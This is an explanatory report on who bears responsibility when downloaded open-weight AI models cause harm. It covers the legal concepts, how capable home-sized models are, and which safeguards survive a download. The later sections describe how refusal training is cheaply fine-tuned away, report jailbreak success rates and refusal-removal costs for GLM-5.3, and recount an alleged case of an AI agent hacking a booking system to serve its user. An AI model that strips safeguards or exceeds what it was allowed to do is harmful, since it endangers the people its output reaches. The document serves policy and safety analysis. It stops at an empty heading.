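# Who is responsible when AI models run on users' own hardware cause harm

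## What changes when a model runs on the user's own machine?

Most people use AI models as online services. A question typed into ChatGPT or Claude travels to a data center, and the company that built the model sends back an answer. But Meta, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, among others, also publish models that anyone may download. A downloaded model needs no further contact with the company, and often no internet connection, so the company cannot monitor it, correct it or switch it off. *Local AI Governance* (Sokhansanj, 2025) reviewed the literature on AI policy and found that much of it implicitly assumes that a known company runs its models in data centers a regulator can see.

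### Weights, and the computers that run them

A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers (usually billions of them) that a developer sets through training. To use the weights, a program has to load them and carry out inference, the calculation that turns an input into an output. For a language model, the program splits the input into short pieces of text, uses the weights to calculate a probability for every possible next piece, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. None of this requires the developer's computers. Anyone who has the complete weights, the tool that splits the text, a description of the model's structure and the code to run it has a working model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model by the same list.

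A hosted model runs on a provider's computers, and customers reach it through an app or a programming interface (API) that lets their own software send requests. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Most are not open source in the usual sense because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, their developers do not release the training code and data. A locally run model runs on hardware its user controls, such as a phone, a laptop or a hospital's own server.

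Publishing a model's weights is different from running them locally, though people often confuse the two. The developer decides whether to publish the weights, and whoever downloads them decides where to run them. Large models often run on rented servers. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that the graphics processors alone would cost at least $200,000 for Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model at the time. Many users therefore turn to managed hosting, where another organization runs the open-weight model and sells access to it. The host has nearly as much control over its customers as OpenAI has over ChatGPT users. It can require an account, limit the number of requests and block people. Someone who rents a bare server and installs the model there has more freedom. The cloud company typically does not read the requests, but it knows who pays the bill and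 can close the account.

A developer can also host a model first and publish its weights later, as the Chinese company Z.AI did with GLM-5.3 in 2026. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI co-wrote, the company let vetted security partners test the model, then opened wider access through an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Until it published the weights, Z.AI could still have withdrawn the model.

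The same distinction mattered for Google in the autumn of 2025, when Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee complained that Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, had fabricated criminal allegations against her. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its web tool for developers, though VentureBeat reported that the model stayed available through the API. Blackburn then objected, in a letter published in *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025), that developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of applications. She was the injured party and the letter is a political document, but she was right on this point. Removing the hosted copy did not affect the downloaded copies. She also demanded that Google shut its models down until it could control them. Google could do that with Gemini, its hosted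 flagship, but it had no means of shutting down copies of Gemma on other people's machines.

### The same request by two routes

Suppose someone asks a model to write an email that imitates a bank and tells the reader to confirm a password.

On a hosted service, the user usually signs in first, so the provider can tie the request to an account. Software on the provider's server can screen the request and add the provider's standing instructions before the model processes it. Developers train most commercial models to decline harmful requests, so the model may refuse. If it doesn't, another filter can check the output and withhold it before the user sees it.

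A provider that hosts its model can still act after an answer has gone out. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, requires 30-day retention of customer data for its Fable 5 model so that it can study attempts to get around the safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A provider that notices a run of fake bank emails can close the account or tighten the filters for all users. It can also return to an earlier model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's reversal of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o after outside evaluators had found excessive flattery and encouragement of self-harm. The provider can also stop the service. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos 5. *How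 Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic disabled both models worldwide because it could not verify each user's nationality in real time.

These powers do not always work. Anthropic concedes in the same statement that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to at least some jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer requests it should decline. Tse and colleagues add that customers can sometimes override a hosted model's guardrails by fine-tuning it (training it further on new examples) through the provider's own service. A host still has an opportunity to prevent harm, even if it does not always succeed, and that opportunity matters a good deal when deciding who is responsible.

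Running a model on a laptop involves fewer steps. The user has already downloaded the weights from a repository, a site such as Hugging Face that stores and distributes them, along with a program to run them. The repository could have asked for a name or refused the download, but it cannot control what the user does with that copy later. The user types a request into the program, and the laptop's processor does the inference. The developer's refusal training is part of the weights, so the model may well still refuse. But the user can train the refusals away or download a version with them already removed. Filters outside the weights exist only if the app maker or the user has installed them, and Casper and colleagues call them trivial for the user to disable. Any log stays on the user's disk unless the program reports back to its maker.

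A developer that later discovers a fault can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), for two open-weight models, acknowledges that the company can neither add safeguards nor revoke access after release. The larger model had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote. A repository can take a model down, which stops many casual users but does not remove existing copies. Hugging Face quickly removed a model that its maker had trained on a notoriously hateful section of the forum 4chan, but Sokhansanj reports that people could still download it elsewhere.

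The developer's license terms still formally bind users. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) casts doubt on how much practical security they offer, citing the alleged military use of Meta's open-weight models despite an explicit ban in the license.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) adds rate limits and abuse investigations to the list of things a host can do, and concludes that a developer loses every one of these powers over a copy once somebody has downloaded it. Other parties pick up some of them:

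| Power | Hosted by the developer | Open weights on a rented server | On the user's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Developer, through training and service rules | Whoever runs the model; refusal training works until someone removes it | Refusal training only, until the user removes it |
| Log | Developer | Whoever runs the model; the cloud company has billing records | User; app maker if the program reports back |
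| Filter | Developer | Whoever runs the model | App maker by default; the user can switch it off |
| Update | Developer, for all customers at once | Whoever runs the model | User, who may decline |
| Suspend | Developer, for one account or for all | Managed host or cloud company, for its own customers | Nobody outside |
| Recall | Developer, by ending the service | Nobody; a host can only stop serving its own copy | Nobody; a repository can only stop new downloads |

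### The parties, and what each controls

With a hosted service, one company often trains the model, stores it, builds the app and monitors its use. With open weights, several parties share this work. The developer trains the model and first publishes its weights. A modifier changes those weights, for example by fine-tuning, and uses or republishes the result. A repository distributes both the original and modified versions. An app maker supplies the program that runs the model, or builds the model into a product. The user gives the model a task. The victim may be a user who follows bad medical advice, or a stranger who opens a malicious email written with the model.

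In *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert (2026) proposes that each party should answer for the choices that were theirs to make. Developers control training, testing, documentation and the decision to release. Repositories control what they display about a model's origin, which security checks they run on files and whom they admit. Product builders decide what data and tools the model can reach, which actions need a person's approval and what the system records. Users control whether they deliberately misuse the model. Buytaert, who founded the open-source publishing software Drupal, is not neutral and says openly that he favors open weights. The principle still makes sense, because liability gives people a financial motive to prevent harm, and that motive has no use when they could not have prevented it.

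The principle is hard to apply here because a developer has complete control over a model until its release and almost none afterward. Both sides in a lawsuit can use it. The developer's lawyers will say that the user was in control when the harm occurred, and the victim's lawyers will say that the developer chose to give up control, knowing it could never get it back. Buytaert accepts part of the victim's argument. He writes that if a model made catastrophic harm much easier, its release could be the last moment at which anyone had meaningful control. He would leave lesser harms mainly to safeguards in products and rules on their use. For those harms, the principle doesn't settle how much weight the release decision should carry.

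### The legal vocabulary

Negligence is liability for harm that someone causes by failing to take reasonable care. The victim has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to meet it, and caused real damage as a result. A duty of care is roughly an obligation to look out for people whom the conduct might foreseeably hurt. Under strict liability, a defendant can be liable even after taking reasonable care. For example, a person who blasts rock with explosives may have to pay for a neighbor's broken wall however careful the blasting was.

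Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a case from Australia in which a man asked his AI agent, a program that uses a model to take actions, to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another customer. Under negligence, that customer would have to show that the model maker, the cloud host, the company that customized the agent or the man himself had failed to take a reasonable precaution. Under strict liability, the customer would only have to prove that the agent caused the loss, once a court had decided which of them was responsible for the agent. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American courts are unlikely under current law to hold AI makers strictly liable, at least if the courts consider AI socially useful. Victims would then have to prove carelessness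 in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. The developer of a downloaded model cannot monitor its use, so a case against the developer has to focus on what it did before publishing the model.

Product liability covers those who commercially supply a defective product. The defect may lie in how the maker built the item, in its design or in missing warnings, and for some defects the victim does not have to prove fault. Much of the dispute is over whether a file of weights counts as a product. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a revised European Union directive that makes commercially supplied software a product under no-fault rules and treats those who substantially modify a product as its manufacturers.

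All these claims require proof of causation. A court asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct, and then whether the link is close enough to justify liability. Another person's deliberate crime can break that link. Open-weight models make even the first question harder to answer, because a fraudster without one model might have downloaded another.

Negligence, strict liability and product liability belong to civil law, in which a victim sues for money. Criminal liability lets the state punish an offender, and for serious offenses it usually requires proof of intent or something close to it. Regulatory duties, such as testing or labeling, apply before anyone is harmed, and the fines for breaking them normally go to the state. A regulator can therefore fine a company heavily, and the victim may still have to bring a civil claim to recover a loss.

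### Who had control, and who can pay

Suppose several parties had a hand in the fake bank email. A large company published the model. An anonymous account removed its refusal training and uploaded the result. Someone else downloaded that version, ran it in a free program written by volunteers and sent ten thousand emails, and a retired teacher lost her savings. Tse and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which one skilled team strips a model's safeguards and republishes it, and ordinary users without that skill run it.

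The teacher's best prospect of payment is the developer, which has money, a known address and perhaps insurance, but has had no control over the model since releasing it. The sender had full control, but the teacher may never learn who that was, and even if the police find the sender, there may be no money to collect. The person who modified the model is known only by a username and may be in another country. The central difficulty in the whole subject is that the party best able to pay has the least control after release, while the party in control may be unknown or unable to pay. If responsibility falls on whoever controlled the model at the moment of harm, the teacher probably bears the loss herself. Assigning it to the party with money would make the developer pay for a fraud it could not see or stop. The developer might then stop publishing models, which would hurt the researchers, small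 firms and privacy-minded users who rely on open weights.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on more than 100 experts, says it is unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes, and Tse and colleagues still treated the question as open in November 2026. The question is much easier when the user is an institution. A hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own server controls the whole system, is easy to locate and very likely carries insurance, so a patient injured by the model at least knows whom to sue.

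## How capable are the models people can run at home, and how many run them?

In August 2025, a gaming PC with a top graphics card could run models that matched the best models of six to twelve months earlier on standard tests, according to *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year*, by the research group Epoch AI. Results from 2026 suggest that the lag is still about that long on familiar tests, but that home models do much worse on newer and harder ones. The number of people who run such models is harder to estimate, because software on a laptop doesn't have to report its use to anyone.

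### What fits in memory

A graphics card runs a model fastest when the whole model fits in the card's own memory, so memory limits how large a model people can use at home. Developers give a model's size as its number of parameters, which here means its weights. The memory a model needs is its number of parameters times the bytes each one takes up, plus some working space.

Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits, or two bytes, each. At that precision, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up about 54 GB. Nvidia's RTX 5090, the top gaming card when Epoch AI did its study, cost a little under $2,500 and has 32 GB of memory. Home users make models smaller with quantization, which rounds the weights to shorter numbers. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 different values, while a 4-bit number can take only 16. To limit the rounding error, the file stores a scaling factor for each small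 block of weights, so the 16 steps can be fine in one block and coarse in another. Because the scaling factors also take up space, Epoch AI allows 0.54 bytes per parameter, slightly more than the half byte needed for 4 bits.

The programmer and blogger Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.6-27B*, reports that one Alibaba model takes up 55.6 GB as published and 16.8 GB when its weights are rounded to 4 bits. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, estimates that this rounding lowers a model's score by one to three points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several tests. The best laptop models scored in the forties on that index at the time.

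Most of the working space goes to a cache, where the model stores intermediate results for all the text so far so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for each new token (a short piece of text). Epoch AI sets aside about 7 GB for a cache covering 8,000 tokens and another 2 GB for overhead. On a 32 GB card, that leaves just under 23 GB for weights. At 0.54 bytes per parameter, this is enough for about 42 billion parameters, which Epoch AI rounds to 40 billion. The same calculation gives 27 billion for the previous top card, the 24 GB RTX 4090.

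Longer texts take up more memory, which leaves less room for the model's parameters. Many recent models reason at length before they answer, and Epoch AI estimates that the cache for 20,000 tokens takes about 16 GB. By the same arithmetic, the 32 GB card then has room for only about 25 billion parameters, though there are ways to shrink the cache.

The largest open-weight models are far too large to run at home. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.7 trillion parameters, according to *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (Willison, 2026). Even at 4-bit precision, the weights alone need roughly 920 GB of memory, or 29 top gaming cards.

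Many of these big models are mixtures of experts. Such a model divides much of its network into parts called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a smaller relative of V4 Pro, has 284 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion of them for each token. This saves time because the processor has to read only the weights in use, but all the experts still have to be in memory because the next token may need different ones.

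Mixtures of experts can save a lot of time. A conventional ("dense") model of 70 billion parameters reads about 40 GB of weights for every token at 4 bits, and *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* puts its speed on a 2024 MacBook Pro at 8 to 12 tokens a second. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion per token, and it runs at 40 to 60 tokens a second on the same laptop. Mixtures of experts therefore suit expensive laptops, which have a lot of fairly slow memory, better than gaming cards, whose memory is very fast but small. A gaming PC can keep part of a model in its ordinary memory, but the model will usually run much more slowly.

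The sizes of the first three models below come from *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*. The sizes of the last two are the parameter counts Willison gives multiplied by Epoch AI's figure of 0.54 bytes per parameter.

| Model | Parameters | Compressed size | 32 GB gaming card | 128 GB laptop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | 27 billion | 15 GB | Fits | Fits |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 63 GB | Too big | Fits |
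| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 81 GB, with most weights at about 2 bits | Too big | Fits |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | About 407 GB | Too big | Too big |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.7 trillion | About 920 GB | Too big | Too big |

### How far home-sized models trail the frontier

Epoch AI used these ceilings to decide which models to compare. It considered open-weight models of up to 28 billion parameters for the years when the RTX 4090 was the best gaming card, and up to 40 billion after that. It fitted a straight line to the scores over time of the strongest of these models at each date, and another to the scores of the strongest models of any kind. It then measured the average gap between the two lines in months.

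The lag was 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis index, which at the time included both tests, so the three results are not independent. On GPQA-Diamond, for example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% in December 2024, and LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B, which fits on a 32 GB graphics card, scored 74% the following July.

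On LM Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, small open models lagged the frontier by 12.4 months. Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The LM Arena result is consistent with that warning, since it is harder to tune a model for questions that users make up themselves. But the votes are also an imperfect measure, and by that measure the small models were catching up, gaining 125 points a year while the frontier gained 80.

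Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's research, includes no repeat of the study as of late October 2026. The closest thing to an update is *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (April 2026), by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The company gave Qwen3.5 27B a score of 42, equal to OpenAI's GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting, and Google's Gemma 4 31B a score of 39, equal to GPT-5 at its low setting. GPT-5 had come out eight months earlier, which looks similar to the lag Epoch AI found, but the small models had not matched GPT-5 at its higher reasoning setting.

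The models were also better at some tasks than others. Qwen3.5 beat medium GPT-5 by 55 to 46 on tasks in which the model acts as an agent. But on a test of factual knowledge that penalizes made-up answers, Qwen3.5 scored −42 and Gemma −45, against −10 for GPT-5. Artificial Analysis found that small models generally do badly on this test and that more reasoning doesn't close the gap, presumably because a model with fewer parameters has less room to store facts. So a home model may write good software but still invent a drug dose or a criminal record. Invented facts like these are the most likely source of injury from honest use.

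By August 2026 the comparison looked even better for home users. Alibaba's new Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on the index, as Willison reported, one point behind GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which are 28 and 63 times its size. The top score that month was 63, for Claude Opus 5, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Qwen 3.8 27B, which fits on a gaming card, came within three points of GPT-5.5, a leading model that OpenAI had released in April. GPT-5.5 scored 55 in June on an almost identical version of the index, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

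### Open against closed, at any size

In a separate comparison published in May 2026, Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models of any size with the best closed models, whose developers don't release the weights. It found that the best open-weight model had trailed the frontier by four months on average since January. Most of the leading open models in this comparison need a server.

That figure depends on a generous definition of catching up. For each day from January 1 to May 28, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date on which no frontier model had been significantly better. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, it recalculated them many times from random samples of the data and counted the open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher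 than the frontier model's, the lag grew to six months.

The difference in scores also supports the longer figure. It averaged 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI has calculated that the frontier rises 14 points a year, so 8 points equals about seven months of progress.

Both lags are measured from the same frontier, so they should not be added together. The shorter one is the time until someone who can rent a large server gets a capability that its developer can no longer withdraw, and the longer one is the time until someone with a gaming PC gets it. A criminal group can probably rent the server, while a lone fraudster or a patient looking for medical advice is more likely to use a gaming PC.

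In computer security, estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier are close to Epoch AI's. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten in most of 2025. It treats the network result as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3.

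### Tests that developers have not seen

These comparisons are only as reliable as the tests. A developer can train on public test questions, or on very similar ones, and raise a model's score without making it more useful. Epoch AI acknowledges that its four-month estimate of the gap between open-weight and closed models may be too low, for two reasons. Open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder at the public ones. Closed labs also don't always release their best models, and the estimate leaves out models that outsiders can't test.

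In April 2026, when Artificial Analysis published *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), the best open-weight models were only six points behind GPT-5.5 on its index. In October the company replaced that index with a harder fifth version, which mostly uses private data. Qwen 3.8 27B scores 20 on the new index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B*. That is well above the median of 11 for comparable models, and Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* ranks it among the top two of its size. But Muse Ember, a cheap model from Meta, scores 36, according to Artificial Analysis.

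The machine learning researcher Raschka cautions that scores from different versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models, so the fall from 52 to 20 does not mean that the model got worse. Comparing rivals on the same version is more informative. In August Qwen was 11 points behind the best model in the world, and by November it was 16 points behind a budget one. Some of that change reflects newer competitors, some probably reflects longer and harder tasks, and some reflects questions that nobody could prepare for in advance. The published scores don't show how much each contributed, but they make it hard to believe that home models are only a few months behind at demanding work.

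### What home models are like to use

Willison tried the same model, a 17 GB file, on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory and on a small Nvidia desktop. *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model could write working software, operate tools and locate objects in photographs. It also answered questions about a large body of code by opening and reading the files itself.

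The model was slow. At its default setting, it spent 21 minutes and more than 22,000 tokens of reasoning on a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle. With reasoning off, it took just over two minutes but drew a worse bicycle. Willison got 15 to 30 tokens a second, compared with 74 from OpenAI's hosted GPT-5.6 Sol. The low speed is mostly due to the hardware. His laptop can read 614 GB of memory a second, and a dense model has to read all 17 GB for each token, so even in theory it could produce only about 36 tokens a second. The desktop machine ran about 72% faster with a technique in which a mechanism that needs less computation guesses several tokens ahead and the full model checks them.

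Other programmers describe much the same trade-off. Pedal Assist Coding reports good results on a Mac Studio, but some jobs took 15 to 20 times as long as with Claude Sonnet. Georgi Gerganov, who created the widely used local runner llama.cpp, used the earlier Qwen3.6 27B almost daily for what he called small mundane tasks, in a comment that Willison (2026) reposted. These are skilled people with expensive machines, so their experience is weak evidence about the average PC owner.

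Slow generation offers little protection against misuse, though it is a nuisance for somebody waiting for an answer. At 20 tokens a second, a laptop could write a 200-token fraudulent email in ten seconds and ten thousand different ones in about 28 hours.

### What will fit next

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracks the best open-weight model that would run on the most expensive MacBook Pro. The best model's score on version 4 of the Artificial Analysis index rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026, while the laptop's maximum memory stayed at 128 GB. The article attributes the gain to mixtures of experts, more aggressive quantization and better training of small models. This is good evidence that the models people can run at home can improve quickly without better hardware.

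The article's forecast is weaker. It calculates that scores doubled every 10.7 months and projects about 75 by May 2027. Doubling at that rate would give about 102, but the index averages test scores with a maximum of 100, so scores can't keep doubling. The index also changed in October, so nobody can check the projection directly.

Epoch AI's lag is a more useful rule of thumb. If it still holds, models that run on gaming cards will match the frontier models of December 2026 on standard tests between June and December 2027. Factual knowledge will probably take longer, because it depends more on model size. The lag could also grow if closed models pull ahead. Two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made large jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, and AISI says its results do not predict whether open-weight models will do the same.

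### How many people run them

There is no central record of who runs a model at home, and the available figures measure other things, such as downloads. Casper and colleagues report more than 3 million downloads a month for gpt-oss-120b, but many of those probably went to servers. The model takes up 63 GB, about twice the memory of the best gaming card in Epoch AI's study.

Download counts can overstate how many people run a model, because automated systems may fetch it again each time they start a server or run a test, and because some people try a model once or never open it. The counts can also be too low, since one download can serve every doctor in a hospital. Quantized versions often come from other accounts, so the original developer's count misses them. For example, Willison ran Qwen3.6 from a file compressed by a company called Unsloth, and the version of DeepSeek V4 Flash that fits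 on a laptop comes from a programmer known as antirez. The counts also miss copies that people pass on directly.

Figures from local runners such as Ollama and LM Studio, programs that fetch a model and run it for the user, would come closer to the number of users. They could still overcount, because some installations are inactive and one enthusiast may have both programs on three computers. Models built into phones and PCs could be undercounted, because owners may use one every day without having chosen to download it. Such models can be very small. Tencent's Hunyuan-4B would take up little more than 2 GB at 4 bits per weight, and in Epoch AI's data it scored 61% on GPQA-Diamond, about twice GPT-4's 2023 score.

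None of these counts measures what share of open-weight use is local. The largest models need servers, and people have a reason to use hosted versions of small ones too, because they run faster. Artificial Analysis lists ten cloud companies that offer Qwen3.8 27B, although the model fits on a good laptop.

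## Which safeguards and monitoring survive a download?

The provider's account checks, filters, usage logs and bans don't apply to a downloaded model. Refusal training remains in the weights, but users can train it away. The most durable safeguard so far is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, because users can't extract what the model never learned. This approach also has limits and suits only some dangers.

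### What stays on the server

A provider's input filter is often a second, smaller model trained on examples of harmful and harmless requests. It scores each new message, and the server blocks those above a certain score or sends them for a closer check. A similar filter checks the model's answers. A ban is little more than an entry in the customer database. Anthropic, for example, screens queries for hacking and biological weapons risks and can shut down accounts, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026).

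The weights work just as well without filters or account checks, because calculating the next token requires neither. Developers can publish a filter alongside the weights, which Tse and colleagues count among best practices, but it does nothing unless someone chooses to run it.

Patches also depend on the user, who may have good reasons to wait. A hospital that spent months testing one version may not want to replace it with one that behaves slightly differently, even if the new version fixes a known error. Tse and colleagues warn that a flaw in a popular model can make many products fail in the same way, because they all use the same weights. Each product's maker then has to adopt the fix separately.

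Developers can still learn something about misuse by looking for abuse on their own hosted versions, examining modified copies that people post publicly, and exchanging incident reports with other companies. Tse and colleagues suggest all three but admit that they don't close the gap in monitoring. At best, these methods show what kinds of misuse are happening, but they don't identify the person sending the fake bank emails.

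### Why refusal training comes off

To teach a model to refuse, developers train it on harmful requests paired with refusals. They also have people or other models rate its answers, and adjust the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. When someone asks for the fake bank email, the model is then much more likely to begin a refusal than the email, but it still has the ability to write the email. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 conclusion by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and leaves them in place. Undoing such a small change takes very little computing compared with training a model.

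Users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which ordinary, harmless training examples weakened a model's refusals. A clinic that fine-tunes a model on its appointment letters could make the model less safe without knowing, unless the clinic retests its refusals. So a missing safeguard does not prove that anyone meant to remove it.

People have already caused serious harm by deliberately removing safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

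Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that the larger a model is, the more its dangerous ability increases when its safeguards are removed. A developer that tests only the version that refuses dangerous requests will therefore underestimate the dangerous ability of the model it is about to publish.

### The case of GLM-5.3

Z.AI's GLM-5.3 shows how little refusal training can protect a very capable model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis Anthropic published on September 29, reports that the model can build complete cyberattacks without human help. Five months earlier, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model with that ability. It gave the model only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

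In *Open weights, no brakes*, the blogger Vonk (2026) presents Anthropic's results alongside those of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both evaluators used ExploitBench. In Anthropic's version, the task is to write an exploit (code that turns a software flaw into a break-in) for a known bug in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript.

| Test | How the evaluator counted | GLM-5.3 | Compared with |
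|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, Anthropic | Complete exploits only, every attempt counted | 50 of 410 | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| 100 tasks on open-source software, Anthropic | Full control of the program's execution | 4% | Mythos Preview: 6% |
| ExploitBench, CAISI | Best of three attempts, with partial credit | 61.1% | Best US score: 100% |
| ExploitGym, CAISI | Best of three attempts, with partial credit | 9.4% | Best US score: 44.4% |

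In Anthropic's ExploitBench results, GLM-5.3 succeeded 12% of the time and Mythos Preview 14%. A difference of six successes in 410 attempts could easily be due to chance, and the difference on the other test is even less informative, so these results can't rank the two models. They do show that GLM-5.3 can do something its predecessor could not, since GLM-5.2 scored zero on the 100 tasks. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far but put it about four months behind the best American models. CAISI found larger gaps partly because it counted differently and partly because it compared GLM-5.3 with the best American score on each test.

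Anthropic's researchers also tested GLM-5.3 on real software. One ran it on a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising. The model found several previously unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the bugs to the browser's maintainer. This is a single demonstration by experts, but it is better evidence of practical danger than a two-point difference in a benchmark.

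GLM-5.3 refuses blunt requests to attack critical systems, but Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Hosting partly explains the difference. According to Vonk, the most successful techniques need a kind of access that Anthropic doesn't give its customers, so they could not have worked on Claude however it was trained. The technique with the 64% success rate needs no special access, and Claude refused it, so Claude's safeguards did perform better against that technique.

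Anthropic also modified the model's weights so that it rarely refused requests. According to Vonk, this took about 2,200 hours of processor time and cost roughly $4,400, and Anthropic estimates that a practiced team could do it for about $1,200. The altered model refused only 2% to 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from more than 90%, and did no worse on science questions. Most people who want such a model won't have to pay for this work, because others had put modified versions online within days of the release.

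Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings. It sells access to closed models, GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor, and Anthropic ends its analysis by asking governments to test the models that follow GLM-5.3. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues for more open American models, and Nvidia sells the chips that run them. CAISI's results support Anthropic's findings on the model's ability, though less strongly. The figure for the cost of removing the model's refusals is Anthropic's own, but it fits with years of research by others on how easily this can be done.

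Z.AI held back the weights for about two weeks to finish its safety evaluations and strengthen the safeguards, and it planned to limit the most sensitive cybersecurity functions to verified users, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told them that to the best of his knowledge no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Anthropic nonetheless described the model as released "without meaningful safeguards." Z.AI may well have improved the model's refusals in those two weeks, but somebody who downloads the weights can reverse those changes, and identity checks work only while Z.AI runs the model itself.

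GLM-5.3 needs data-center hardware, so for now "the user's own machine" means a company's server or a rented one. Some of the people who run it there are defenders, and Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that the same abilities help people secure their systems. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) describes evaluations by Graphistry and Semgrep in which even the previous model, GLM-5.2, performed on par with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities. A security team can run such a model on its own network without revealing its unpatched flaws to a provider.

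### Training that resists tampering

Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove. In one approach, a developer training a model simulates an attacker fine-tuning it for a harmful purpose, measures how much the attacker would gain, and adjusts the weights to reduce that gain. The developer repeats this many times, ideally until removing the safeguards would take nearly as much work as training a new model.

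So far the results have been disappointing. Tamirisa and colleagues published a well-known method of this kind, TAR, in 2024. O'Brien and colleagues report that two later groups found TAR withstood fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. O'Brien's group left TAR out of its own experiments because it was expensive and unreliable.

O'Brien and colleagues instead used circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble the lists of numbers it uses to represent text internally, but only when the text is about a forbidden subject. They also used a related technique that disturbs these numbers during training to provoke bad behavior, then trains the model not to produce it. They chose both because earlier tests had found them among the strongest. But attackers can consistently undo existing techniques within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and often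 far fewer. Each step is a small adjustment to the weights after the model processes a batch of examples.

"Unlearning" methods, which try to erase knowledge after training, have done no better. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 100 training examples were enough to reverse them. Tse and colleagues conclude that such methods tend to hide knowledge rather than remove it. They also warn that durability tests can mislead, so a developer may honestly believe that a weak safeguard is strong.

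### Leaving the knowledge out

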